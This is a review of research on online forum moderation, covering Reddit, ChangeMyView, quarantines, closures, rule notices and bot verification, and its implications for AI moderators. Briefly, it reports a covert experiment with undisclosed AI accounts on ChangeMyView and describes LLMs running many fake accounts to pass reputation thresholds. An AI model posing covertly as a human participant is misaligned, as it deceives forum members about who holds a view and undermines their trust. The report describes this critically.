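# What research on forum moderation implies for AI systems that mediate contentious public discussion

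## What makes an argument productive and what moderators do

Online forums are websites and apps where people post messages and reply to one another in public. Moderation covers all the ways a forum governs that participation: admission, rules, removal of messages, sanctions, facilitation and ranking. It matters most in contentious discussion, where people disagree on a question that affects their values, interests or identity. Researchers have studied how human moderators handle such discussion for about two decades. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, can now do much of the same work because they can read, judge and write messages. The research on human moderators gives a baseline for judging them.

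The failure of CommuniTree, a bulletin board that opened in the San Francisco Bay area in 1978, shows why forums have moderators. The board relied on the goodwill of a small group of academics and computing hobbyists. Its designers opposed censorship and wrote the software so that operators could not screen incoming messages and could hardly delete old ones. After Apple began supplying computers to American schools in 1982, teenagers found the board and filled its disk with obscenities. The operators had to wipe the disk almost daily, and the board failed within a few months (Seering, 2020, *Reconsidering Community Self-Moderation*).

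### Who runs a forum

Much of the research took place on Reddit, an American discussion site made up of many separate communities, or subreddits. Members post, comment and vote messages up or down. Each community has volunteer moderators, who write its rules and can remove posts and ban users there. Reddit's employees, or "admins", enforce a further policy that applies across the site. In a report to the state of California on the first half of 2024, Reddit stated that volunteers perform most moderation actions without the company's involvement. Its terms nevertheless let it overturn any moderator's decision or dismiss the moderator. Staff seem to use that power rarely, since most volunteers never experience interference from the platform, according to Seering's review.

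Software does part of the sorting. Reddit's own systems look for messages that may break the sitewide policy, remove them automatically when confidence is high, and otherwise pass them to staff. Communities can also set up AutoModerator, an older tool that acts on keywords and patterns the moderators choose. Moderators of busy communities also depend heavily on members' reports, but some users abuse the reporting system by joining together to report an opponent or by flooding moderators with false reports.

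A rule is a written statement of what a community allows or forbids, and a norm is a shared expectation about behaviour. Psychologists distinguish injunctive norms, which concern what people approve of, from descriptive norms, which concern what people see others do. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, treat a community's rules as written injunctive norms. In its content policy, Reddit attributes a community's culture both to the rules that moderators enforce and to members' votes and discussions. These influences can conflict, as when a forum forbids insults but its busiest threads are full of them. A newcomer who reads both the rule and the threads may conclude that the rule is optional.

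Moderators sometimes relax the written rules on purpose. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, interviewed and observed 26 moderators and 13 ordinary members of 13 communities on Reddit, Discord and three other platforms. All 13 communities had times or places where moderators did this, which the researchers call "release valves". On a Discord server about unidentified flying objects, the rules banned personal attacks and message spam. In a channel set aside for conflict, moderators let members call each other names for hours but still removed racist slurs and bullying. An AI system given only the posted rules would flag much of that channel. The sample is small, and several of the researchers work at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation software.

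### Removing content and facilitating talk

Moderation, in the wide sense, includes both removal and facilitation. Removal means taking a post or comment out of public view after publication. Facilitation means taking part in a discussion to improve it, for example by asking questions, drawing in quiet members or summarising. Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, point out that computer scientists tend to use "moderation" only for flagging and removal, while social scientists more often write about facilitation.

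Volunteer moderators routinely combine protecting the community with coaching its members. Abonizio and colleagues call these "shielding" and "shepherding", and found that moderators chose between them largely by judging a person's intent. Seering compares moderators to community leaders and describes how they usually begin with a private message or a short reply, move on to a stern warning or a brief time-out, and ban a person who continues. For rape threats and similar abuse, they often ban the person immediately. One moderator of a small Discord server quietly removed a petition that broke a rule against solicitation, then posted an explanation of the rule. When two regulars quarrelled later in the same session, he muted both temporarily and messaged them privately. Many moderators described shepherding as the most meaningful part of their work, but removals left them little time for it.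 They wanted help with it, such as draft explanations they could edit, but did not want a machine to take it over.

### Measures of a productive discussion

Whether any of this works depends on what counts as success. Theorists of deliberation, meaning a respectful exchange of reasons among equals, offer four standards. *AI and Deliberation* (Friess, Weinmann and Warné, 2025) defines them as follows. Civility is respectful interaction. Rationality means that participants give reasons for their views and contest the reasons of others. Reciprocity means that they respond to each other's statements, and in a contentious discussion, replies to opponents matter most. Equality means that everyone has the same rights and a real opportunity to take part. Studies of forums often also measure whether anyone changed their view and whether members stay.

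Some qualities of a productive argument are easy to measure. The standard measure of equality of participation is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 when one person writes nearly everything. Other qualities need a reader's judgement, and Korre and colleagues report that human raters are slow, expensive and often disagree about anything subjective. LLMs match human raters at labelling the structure of arguments, but do worse at assessing a whole discussion.

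The measures also conflict. Suppose Mara proposes on a town forum that Mill Street be closed to cars. Five neighbours thank her and say it is a lovely idea. The thread is civil, but nobody has disagreed. Then Joel, who runs a hardware shop on the street, writes that only someone who has never carried a bag of cement could have suggested this. He adds that he counted his customers for two weeks and half of them drive. Mara asks how he counted, and after he explains, she decides she would close the street only on Sundays.

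Joel's comment is rude, but it is also the first to contain evidence or answer an opponent, and it changed someone's mind. Removing it would make the thread more civil but lower its score on reasons, reciprocity and changed views. If the moderator leaves it up, Mara and Joel write most of the thread, and a neighbour who meant to speak for residents without cars reads the jibe and never posts again. A moderator could avoid part of this dilemma through facilitation, by asking Joel to keep the count but remove the jibe about cement.

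### ChangeMyView

Much of the evidence on contentious discussion comes from one subreddit, ChangeMyView (CMV), which Kal Turnbull, a Scottish teenager, founded in 2013. It had about 1.1 million weekly visitors in March 2026. A poster states a view and invites others to argue against it. Anyone with a Reddit account can reply or vote (*I understand your perspective*, 2026). Controversial and even offensive views are welcome as long as the poster is open to changing them, according to the instructions for a moderation experiment in *Venire* (2024).

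Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, list the rules as they stood at the time. Posters had to:

- explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters;
- hold the view personally and be open to changing it;
- sum it up in the title;
- be ready to start answering replies within three hours.

Commenters had to:

- challenge some part of the view, or ask a clarifying question, when replying directly to the post;
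- avoid rudeness and hostility;
- refrain from accusing anyone of being unwilling to change their view;
- acknowledge a change in their own view;
- contribute something meaningful.

Musi and colleagues matched most of these rules to those that argumentation theorists propose for an ideal critical discussion. The three-hour rule, for example, enforces the duty to defend a claim when someone challenges it. The forum's rules address some of the measures above by requiring reasons, replies, disagreement and civility, but they don't address how evenly members participate.

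CMV also settles the Mill Street dilemma firmly in favour of civility. *Thread With Caution* (2022) reproduces the text of CMV's Rule 2, which tells rude commenters, "Your comment will be removed even if the rest of it is solid." Joel's customer count would therefore be removed along with the rest of his comment. The rule makes no exception for people who were provoked, and it asks members to report insults instead of returning them.

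The forum's best-known device is the delta. When a comment shifts a poster's view, the poster replies to it with the Greek letter Δ and explains how and why their view changed. As Tan and colleagues describe in *Winning Arguments* (2016), a program called DeltaBot then confirms the award and keeps a public leaderboard. The Next Web (2019) reported that other members can award deltas too, but Tan and colleagues counted only those from the original poster. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) reports that only roughly 1% of replies had a delta in a corpus of 100,170 posts and 5.8 million replies.

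A delta is unusually useful to researchers because the person who was persuaded marks the moment it happened. But a delta can mark a very small shift, and it doesn't show whether silent readers were persuaded, how long the change lasted or whether the new view is closer to the truth. A courteous style doesn't reliably earn a delta. Musi and colleagues examined concessions such as "you are right about this, but", which rhetoricians have long recommended as persuasive, and found them about equally common in comments that won a delta and comments that did not. Courtesy may make little difference where the rules already require so much of it.

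Enforcement is mostly manual. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, CMV's moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018, about 19 a day. They do not remove comments for their topic or viewpoint. A removal is a public formal warning. A notice replaces the comment's text, and a moderator usually replies with the reason and instructions for appealing. A third removal within six months leads to a temporary ban. According to one moderator, bans lengthened from three days to 30 and then became permanent.

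However, CMV's members chose to hear opposing arguments, so a technique that works on them may fail in a forum where people come to find allies.

### Four jobs for an AI system

An AI system can play four roles in a forum. An AI moderator judges whether content breaks a rule and flags or removes it. In the Mill Street thread, it would flag Joel's jibe. An AI facilitator steers a discussion without ruling on violations, and might suggest gentler wording to Joel before he posts. A system that ranks and summarises decides what busy readers see. It could put Joel's customer count at the top, or practise bridging, which means ranking content by approval from people who usually disagree instead of by total approval. An AI participant joins the argument, with or without disclosing that it is an AI. University of Zurich researchers used undisclosed AI accounts this way on CMV in an experiment that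 came to light in 2025.

Research on how AI might improve online discussions has focused mainly on rationality. Friess and colleagues searched for work on AI in online discussions in June and July 2022, narrowed 407 candidates to 171 articles and sorted them by the standard of deliberation they addressed. An article could count under more than one standard. They counted 115 articles on rationality, 34 on civility, 15 on reciprocity and nine on equality, while 27 addressed none of the four. Much of the work on rationality analyses text without intervening in discussions. For example, 66 articles deal with the structure of debates, often by automatically detecting claims and predicting which ones agree or contradict each other. The civility articles are mostly about detecting hate speech, cyberbullying and similar abuse.

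The reviewers can only speculate about the reasons. A program can find an insult or a claim in a single comment, but reciprocity and equality often appear only across a whole discussion. Equality also depends heavily on who joins, which is settled before any tool inside the discussion can act. The reviewers warn that researchers who pursue what is easy to measure may neglect what matters to democracy, and that tools tuned to verbal politeness and formal argument could favour people with more education.

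Article counts measure attention rather than success, and the search predates ChatGPT. LLMs have since made it easier to attempt work on whole discussions, but the focus on policing has continued. Abonizio and colleagues found in 2026 that investment still goes mainly into tools for removing harmful content and excluding bad actors.

### Why causal evidence needs an experiment

Forums with active moderators may well be more civil than those without, but this is weak evidence that moderation causes the civility, because people choose their forums. Those who come to CMV already want to hear the other side and might behave well without moderators. Bad quarrels can also lead forums to recruit more moderators, which makes moderation look harmful.

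Comparing the same people before and after a sanction avoids some of these problems but creates another. Someone whose comment a moderator has just removed was probably in an unusually heated argument, and might have calmed down anyway. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this comparison cannot separate the effect of the removal from the effect of having written the offending comment. They also cite a study of the streaming site Twitch in which spam rose after moderators banned spammers, but rose far more in a comparable period without bans. A before-and-after comparison alone would have made the bans look like a failure.

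In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives the treatment. The researcher J. Nathan Matias arranged roughly this on Reddit's science forum, where chance determined whether each new thread displayed the forum's rules at the top. With enough threads, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a clear gap in later behaviour must come from the notice. The result still describes only one forum at one time, and some treatments are hard to randomise ethically. Srinivasan and colleagues refused to have comments deleted at random in a community that was working well. They instead studied the hours that often pass between a bad comment and its removal, when some commenters keep posting without knowing that a moderator will step in.

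## Who may join a community and who is kept out

Forums govern a discussion before anyone posts in it. Moderators limit the topic, turn away new accounts and ban people, and the company that runs the site can hide or close a whole community. These limits each keep out some people who would have spoiled the discussion and some who would have improved it. Reddit did not choose at random which communities to hide or close, so researchers have had to compare communities before and after Reddit acted, or with similar ones it left alone.

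### Topic limits, thresholds and bans

A topic limit filters by subject and sometimes by source. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) reports that moderators of r/politics, for example, accept links only to news outlets on a published list. The list blocks hoaxes, but it would also block a sound report from a small local paper that nobody had thought to add.

Large communities tend to have stricter rules. Reddit users interviewed for *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022) said that big subreddits need them because they attract more bad behaviour, while members of a small subreddit can correct each other with votes and reprimands. Moderators of r/Indieheads, a music forum, limit how often people may post, require particular titles and tags, and forbid some kinds of members' own content. These rules keep the feed good, but they also stop members from sharing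 amateur performances or just chatting. A member of a vintage audio forum thought such restrictions got in the way of building a community.

Thresholds filter people by their history on the site. An account-age threshold makes people wait a set number of days before they can post. A reputation threshold requires a minimum score, which on Reddit comes from other members' votes. Moderators use thresholds against spam, trolls and bots. Thresholds also slow down banned people who return with new accounts, but they hold back honest newcomers too. If a wheelchair user joins the town forum to explain what closing Mill Street would mean for her, but has to wait 30 days, the argument will be over before she can post. In contentious discussions, someone who argues well for an unpopular view may never reach the required score, because members often vote for what they agree with.

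Bans are based on conduct, so they are more precise than thresholds. But a banned person can easily open a new account. Bans also shut out people whom a moderator has misjudged or who would have behaved better after a warning. CMV reduces that risk by banning people only after several removals, and only briefly at first.

### Sudden growth

These filters matter most when a forum grows quickly. Internet users call a permanent flood of newcomers an "Eternal September", after September 1993, when new users began joining Usenet discussion groups all year round instead of mainly at the start of the academic year. r/NoSleep, a subreddit for original horror stories, faced a similar influx in May 2014, when Reddit began subscribing every new user to it automatically. The forum had taken four years to reach 240,000 subscribers. Kiene and colleagues (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, interviewed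 members, writers and moderators and concluded that the forum came through without major harm. They credit the systems that enforced its norms and limited the damage when someone broke them.

Members of a horror-story forum have less to argue about than members of a political one, and interviews with members may miss people who left because of the growth. Other research supports the same conclusion, however. *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), a study of the fast-growing subreddit r/antiwork, cites work showing that communities can keep their quality after an influx, and that sudden spikes disrupt small communities more than large ones. A temporary threshold is therefore easiest to justify for a small forum on a divisive subject, for instance in the week after a newspaper links to it.

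### Quarantine

Reddit quarantines communities that it considers offensive but does not want to close. Visitors must click through a warning page, and Reddit hides the community from search results, recommendations and general feeds. Members can carry on as before. Quarantine therefore filters out people who would have found the community by chance, including critics who might have argued with its members.

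*Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studies Reddit's quarantine of two forums. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum with over 250,000 subscribers, in September 2018, and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump with over 750,000, in June 2019. The researchers analysed more than 85 million posts and comments, about 11 million from the two forums and the rest from 200 other subreddits where many of the same people posted. For each forum, they fitted a trend to the six months before the quarantine and measured how far later activity departed from its projection. They also checked whether the change was more extreme than in the comparison subreddits.

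After Reddit quarantined the two forums, the number of first-time posters fell by 79.5% in r/TheRedPill and by 58% in r/The_Donald. Publicity about the quarantines did not bring the influx of curious visitors that some had feared. Total posting fell by 52% in r/TheRedPill but hardly changed in r/The_Donald. The researchers found no significant change in the use of 1,300 misogynistic terms in the first forum or 100 racist terms in the second. The quarantines therefore limited recruitment without reforming the members, although Reddit had told r/TheRedPill's moderators that it would lift the quarantine only after a sustained reduction in misogyny.

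The direction of the quarantines' effect on newcomers is more certain than its size. Newcomers also declined significantly in 89 of the 100 comparison subreddits for r/TheRedPill and 63 of the 100 for r/The_Donald. The researchers think the quarantines probably discouraged newcomers in those subreddits too, but a wider decline on Reddit could explain part of the fall. They also could not separate the effect of the warning page from that of disappearing from search results.

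Reddit went further with r/The_Donald. In February 2020 it removed several moderators and allowed only approved users to start new threads. It closed the forum that June, after people had stopped posting. Trujillo and Cresci (2022), in *Make Reddit Great Again*, examined this sequence using more than 15 million posts. They focused particularly on 2,239 core members who had posted at least once a week for the 30 weeks before the quarantine. These members were about 1% of those who posted but wrote more than half of the comments.

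In the 30 weeks after the quarantine, core members wrote 27% fewer comments in the forum than the earlier trend predicted. The first study probably missed this decline because it measured the change at the moment of quarantine, when a burst of posts raised activity for about two days.

The effect on toxicity is less clear, but the quarantine seems to have reduced it only temporarily. Trujillo and Cresci scored comments with Perspective, Jigsaw's software for detecting hateful or aggressive language. The share of core members' comments that it rated severely toxic dropped at once, then climbed, and had passed its earlier level after about six months. Trujillo and Cresci conclude that the quarantine increased toxicity in the long term. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, since toxicity was already rising before the quarantine and averaged 6% below the forecast over the following 30 weeks.

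The restriction of February 2020 had stronger effects on what core members did elsewhere on Reddit. They started 33% fewer threads there than forecast, but the share of their comments rated severely toxic was about 3% above the forecast. Before the quarantine, 67% of the news they shared outside the forum came from unreliable outlets. This rose to 72% between the two measures and 75% after the restriction. The news figures are simple before-and-after comparisons, and the period included the start of the pandemic and an election campaign, so Reddit's measures may explain only part of the change.

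### Closure, migration and separate spaces

Closing a community shuts out everyone in it, including members who never wrote anything hateful. It may also spread the hateful members across the site. Some designers of online communities recommend giving people who want to fight a separate place to do it, a guideline known as "take it outside". The conflict channel on the Discord server about unidentified flying objects is one example. By the same reasoning, a hateful forum might be useful because it keeps the hatred in one place.

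In 2015, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and r/CoonTown, which was devoted to racist abuse of Black people. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) listed hateful words typical of each forum and compared its members with similar users from elsewhere on Reddit. More of the members' accounts became inactive than the comparison predicted. Among those that stayed active, the gap in hateful language between members and comparison users shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. Members of the closed forums became much more active in over a thousand other subreddits, but hateful language there did not rise significantly.

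The drops of 81% and 91% exaggerate how much people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko point out that the earlier researchers had included comments from the banned forums. Someone who used slurs only in r/fatpeoplehate would show a 100% drop once it closed, even if they wrote exactly as before everywhere else. The result for the other subreddits does not have this flaw. It is evidence against the idea that a hateful forum keeps hate out of neighbouring ones, but not against a supervised space such as the Discord channel, where moderators still removed racist slurs.

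In June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 subreddits under a new rule against hateful content but did not ban their members. Di Lizia and Shevchenko analyzed only comments outside the closed forums. Former members used about 20% fewer slurs there after the closures, even compared with other people in the same threads. This is a much smaller change than the 2015 figures suggest, but it is better evidence that people changed how they wrote. The most active former members also wrote 10% more comments across the rest of Reddit, and there was no sign that they had rebuilt their forums elsewhere on the site.

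The improvement conflicts with the rise in toxicity that Trujillo and Cresci measured among core members of r/The_Donald. Different methods may explain the conflict. A general toxicity score and a count of slurs can move in opposite directions, and comparing within threads removes much of the effect of a heated news week. Toxicity surged, for example, in the weeks after the George Floyd protests began in May 2020.

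Some communities leave the site. Members of r/The_Donald moved to their own website after Reddit restricted the forum in 2020. Members of r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, did the same after Reddit closed it in 2017. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared the 120 days before and after each move. The number of people who posted fell from about 80,000 to 38,500 in the first community and from about 18,100 to 2,300 in the second. The number of newcomers also fell.

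The researchers also report a significant drop in daily posting. Over the full 120 days, however, the total number of posts fell by only about a tenth in the Trump community and rose by about 15% in the incel community. The users who moved had already been unusually active on Reddit. In the Trump community, they also became more toxic, more hostile towards groups such as Democrats and leftists, and more inclined to write in terms of "we" and "they". Most changes in the incel community were not statistically significant. The moves clearly benefited Reddit, but it is unclear whether a smaller, angrier community is better for the wider public than a large one.

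### Whether boundaries work by expelling dissent

A sceptic could reply that any forum becomes peaceful if it throws out the people who disagree. Some forums do this. For example, r/fatpeoplehate banned "fat sympathy", so its members faced no opposition from within. The studies of quarantine and closure counted posts, newcomers, slurs and toxic comments. None directly measured the range of opinion in a discussion, so by their measures a forum that had lost all its dissenters could look like a success.

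After Reddit closed forums in June 2020, their most active former members stayed on the site and wrote more, which suggests that closing a forum need not silence the people in it. But that increase came from members of left-wing forums. Core members of r/The_Donald became less active across Reddit after it restricted their forum, and the site lost whatever disagreement they had brought to other forums along with the abuse. Inside r/The_Donald, cutting off newcomers made little difference to the political slant of the news that members shared, although its range was already narrow.

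CMV shows that a forum can have strict boundaries and still be full of disagreement. It requires posters to be open to changing their view, which may keep away people with the firmest convictions. That is a loss, but the rule applies equally to both sides of any question. The objection is therefore strong against boundaries based on opinion or popularity, such as a ban on sympathy or a minimum vote score, and weaker against those based on conduct. Moderators can still introduce bias by applying a conduct rule more harshly to one side. They could check for this by comparing how often they ban people on each side for the same offence.

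### What AI-written text does to thresholds

Account-age and reputation thresholds deterred spammers and trolls without requiring proof of good faith. Passing them took weeks of plausible participation, and few spammers or trolls would put that much effort into an account that a moderator could ban in a minute. An LLM can write friendly, relevant comments under hundreds of names for as long as necessary, so they still have to wait but no longer have to put in the effort.

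Even before that, some people avoided the wait by buying older accounts. PPC Land's *Reddit profile privacy feature enables bot farms to conceal spam operations* points out that a proposed rule requiring Reddit accounts to be a year old could be evaded this way, because aged accounts are already for sale. Raising a threshold now shuts out more honest newcomers and stops fewer of the accounts it targets.

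Fake participants harm contentious discussion. If one person can pose as thirty, members can no longer tell how many people hold a view, or whether the opponent they are answering is a real participant who could be persuaded. Readers also can no longer treat fluent writing as a rough sign that someone cared enough to make an effort.

### Rules against AI-written posts

Reddit allows AI-written posts unless a community's moderators forbid them, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Pang, Wang and colleagues report in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) that moderators of the question-and-answer forums r/AskHistorians and r/AskScience ban AI submissions. In their survey of 217 people and interviews with 11 more experienced users, more active members of such communities seemed to favour stricter rules and labels, while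 less active users were more willing to let AI and human answers compete.

A ban on AI-written comments is hard to enforce. Moderators have only limited tools for detecting AI text, and when most comments are human, even a fairly accurate detector will lead them to accuse many innocent people. Suppose LLMs wrote 50 of a forum's 1,000 comments, and a detector catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It would flag 40 AI comments and about 48 human ones, so more than half of the flagged comments would be human. Real error rates vary with the detector, the language and the length of the text, and a two-sentence comment contains little evidence for any detector to use.

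Many comments also combine human and AI work. If a resident writes her argument about Mill Street in Polish and has an LLM translate it, she breaks a ban on AI text even though every idea is hers. Such a ban can exclude people who write poorly in the forum's language and would not comment without AI help. Asking people to disclose AI help instead would exclude fewer of them, but it relies on their honesty.

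False accusations are not new. Reddit published a list of accounts it suspected of working for a Russian propaganda operation, and *In the fight against pro-Kremlin bots, tech companies are suspending regular users* (Global Voices, 2018) reports that several probably belonged to ordinary people. AI has made the suspicion more common. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, a user has complained of wrongly deleted answers, and disputes over unclear AI policies led to a moderators' strike in 2023. Pang and colleagues also cite research in which merely suspecting that AI was involved lowered people's trust in each other. In an argument, calling an opponent a bot is also an easy way to dismiss them without answering. Moderators can limit the harm by treating a detector's result as a reason to check the account's history or ask its owner a question, not as proof.

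### Reddit's checks on accounts

Reddit has shifted its attention from what is posted to the account that posts it. After the covert Zurich experiment on CMV became public in 2025, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would need to know whether users were human, Social Media Today reported. He set out the measures on 25 March 2026 in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", summarised in PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Permitted bots would carry an "App" label, and users would get better ways to report suspicious accounts. Reddit would also keep deleting bot and spam accounts. It was already removing about 100,000 a day, according to CyberInsider's *Reddit to crack down on AI bots while protecting user anonymity*.

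The other measure was human verification, which Reddit requires only of accounts that show signs of automation. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. The first methods were Face ID and passkeys, which are login keys stored on a device and unlocked with a fingerprint, face or code. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit was also considering World ID, a system from a company run by Sam Altman that scans people's faces with an orb-shaped device.

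In July 2026 Reddit announced that it was using LLMs to look for coordinated fake behaviour, starting when someone creates an account. It reported catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of the year and cancelling nearly two million fake votes a day. Reddit also claimed that users saw 20% less spam, but news reports differ on the baseline. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* gives the previous three months, while The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) gives the same quarter a year earlier.

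These figures cover what Reddit caught, but don't show how many fake accounts it missed or how many real people it stopped. The number of real people stopped matters more when the check comes before the first post. Someone whose comment disappears can cite it in an appeal, but someone stopped at registration has no comment to cite, and the moderators of the community they wanted to join may never hear of them.

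Verification has a different weakness. A passkey shows that somebody unlocked a device, but not that they wrote the comment. Anyone can pass the check and then paste in text from an LLM, and a determined group could pay people to verify accounts, much as spammers already buy old ones. The check's main benefit is that it makes running many accounts harder again, since someone with 500 accounts now needs a person and a device available whenever Reddit challenges one of them.

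### The privacy cost of verification

How much privacy users give up for this benefit depends on the method. Huffman has said that Reddit wants to confirm that "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". A passkey comes close to this because the fingerprint or face scan stays on the device. Still, Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* reported that Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian doubted he could persuade the site's users to accept face-scanning. Government ID takes away much more privacy. Reddit does not prefer it, but age-verification laws may require it in countries such as Britain and Australia and in some American states, according to Slashdot.

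Age checks and bot checks serve different purposes, but both require users to prove something about themselves. In December 2026 Reddit announced age checks for users it believes are under 18, after introducing similar ones in Britain, the European Union, Australia and Brazil. Sanders (2026), in *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement*, describes widespread anger. Many users said they might delete their accounts if they had to show government ID, and some objected to Persona, a partner company that has faced criticism over its handling of private data. Users who threaten to leave may not do so, and Reddit expects most users never to see a check. Reddit also plans to make everyone log in to browse, partly to stop automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026).

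Privacy settings also protect people who abuse them. When Reddit let users hide their posting history, the change gave them some protection from strangers who search old comments for material to use against them, but it also made spam networks harder for moderators to spot.

For contentious discussion, a light check on suspicious accounts is probably worthwhile, provided that people who fail it can appeal. Compulsory ID is much harder to justify as a defence against bots. It would make mass fakery more expensive, but it would not show who wrote a comment. It would also discourage the people who risk most by speaking under their own names, such as an employee who criticises the town's largest employer or a doubter in a devout family, and these are often the dissenters a forum most needs to keep.

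## Visible rules and wording help before a message is posted

Newcomers to a forum can learn how its members argue from the posted rules and the comments already in the thread. Before a newcomer posts a message, moderators can put the rules where they will be seen, software can check the draft, and an LLM can suggest different wording. The writer can then change the message without a public reprimand.

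### Norms that newcomers may not know

Some of what a newcomer needs to know carries over from other forums. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, inferred norms at three levels from 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 top subreddits over ten months. Macro norms hold in most parts of Reddit, meso norms in certain groups of subreddits, and micro norms in single, relatively unusual ones.

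These levels affect what a notice should contain. Someone who has used other subreddits probably knows that moderators remove racist abuse, but may not know that a science forum also removes jokes, or that a reply that only agrees with a CMV post breaks the rules there. A notice that lists everything could make the few local rules hard to find among many familiar ones. The three levels are limited because they are based on removals, which show what moderators punish but not what members approve of.

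### A notice at the top of the thread

Moderators have long disagreed about whether displaying rules helps. Some doubt that a notice will change how harassers behave, while others fear that strict rules will scare off everyone else. In *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, Matias (2016) tested both concerns on r/science, which then had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators.

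In an experiment on one forum, software posted a notice at the top of randomly chosen discussions of journal articles for 29 days in August and September 2016. The notice warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and anything off-topic, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. It added that the forum's 1,200 moderators encouraged respectful discussion. The moderators changed the forum's code so they could not see which threads had the notice, which kept them from judging the two groups differently. The final analysis covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments from newcomers. A comment counted as compliant if moderators left it up.

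The notice increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average. It also raised a newcomer's chance of complying with the rules from 52.5% to about 60.9%. Pacific Standard quotes the published paper as giving the 52.5% baseline and describing an "8.4 percent increase", which could mean a relative increase to only 56.9%, but Matias's own summary gives the effect as 8 percentage points.

The two effects pull the number of violations in opposite directions. Suppose a set of threads would attract 100 newcomer comments without the notice and therefore 170 with it:

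| | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer comments | 100 | 170 |
| Comments that moderators leave up | 52.5 | 103.5 |
| Comments that moderators remove | 47.5 | 66.5 |
| Share removed | 47.5% | 39.1% |

The share of comments that break the rules falls, but the number of rule-breaking comments rises by 40%. The forum also gets almost twice as many acceptable comments from newcomers. The calculation assumes that both average effects hold in the same threads, although busy threads may respond differently from quiet ones. It also assumes that moderators remove all violations and nothing else. The conclusion does not depend on the exact figures, because at 60.9% compliance, removals go up whenever the notice raises newcomer comments by more than about 21%.

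Matias (2016), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, counted removals directly. In ordinary threads, the notice increased the number of comments removed, from newcomers and regulars combined, by 36.1%. This count includes AutoModerator's removals, so it doesn't show how much of the extra work fell to people. Even so, posting a notice may not save a small team work.

The experiment does not show why compliance improved. The software could record only people who commented, so the notice may have changed how newcomers wrote or attracted newcomers who were already more careful. The results also combine comments removed for all kinds of reasons. If the notice mainly discouraged jokes and memes, it would help less in a political forum where the main problem is insults.

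The wording or the setting also seems to matter. The earlier analysis included 24 question-and-answer sessions with prominent scientists, where a notice reduced newcomer comments by 65.5%. That notice was longer, left out the number of moderators and explained how academics could get a label showing their expertise. Matias suggests the emphasis on expertise may have convinced some readers that the forum was not for them. He also suspects these sessions attract people looking for upvotes, so losing some of them might improve the discussion. He had not planned this comparison, and 24 threads are too few to settle it.

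General appeals to good behaviour have worked less well. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people a simulated social media feed and tested seven messages that appeared as they entered. Some described what other people do or approve of, while others encouraged empathy, calm or concern for one's reputation. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. The r/science notice may have worked because it named specific offences in a forum where moderators removed them.

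*Shaping Online Dialogue* (2023) found in Reddit logs that communities that emphasize restricting content more also have more interaction among their users. This suggests that strict rules need not suppress discussion. But large communities tend to write stricter rules, so this pattern alone does not show that the rules cause the interaction.

### How hostility spreads

Newcomers to r/science read the notice in a forum where moderators were removing comments that broke the rules. In other forums, a rule against insults may appear above a thread full of insults. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) tested how much earlier comments and the reader's mood affect trolling, which they defined broadly to include swearing, personal attacks and other conduct that forum guidelines usually forbid.

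Paid online workers first took a five-minute quiz, half with easy questions and half with hard ones, and then saw how their score compared with a supposed average of eight correct answers out of 15. The hard quiz was meant to put people in a bad mood. Everyone then read an article urging women to support Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders for the 2016 Democratic nomination, and had to leave at least one comment. For half of the participants in each group, the first three comments under the article were hostile, including one that called Clinton a liar and a "Wall Street sellout".

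After the easy quiz and harmless comments, 35% of participants' posts were trolling. The share rose to 49% with the hard quiz alone, 47% with the hostile comments alone, and 68% with both. The researchers assigned people to the four conditions in rotation, so differences between the people in each condition are unlikely to explain the results. The percentages are much less useful as estimates for ordinary forums, because everyone had to comment and the topic was a heated election.

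Cheng and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in more than 16 million posts on the news site CNN.com. A quarter of the posts flagged for abuse came from users with no earlier flagged posts. Flagged posts were also more common at times of day when people's moods tend to be worse. Someone who had just written a flagged post in one discussion was more likely to write another in the next, though this tendency faded with time. The researchers could predict trolling better from the state of the discussion and a user's recent posts elsewhere than from the user's whole history. Flags are an imperfect measure because readers sometimes flag comments they just dislike.

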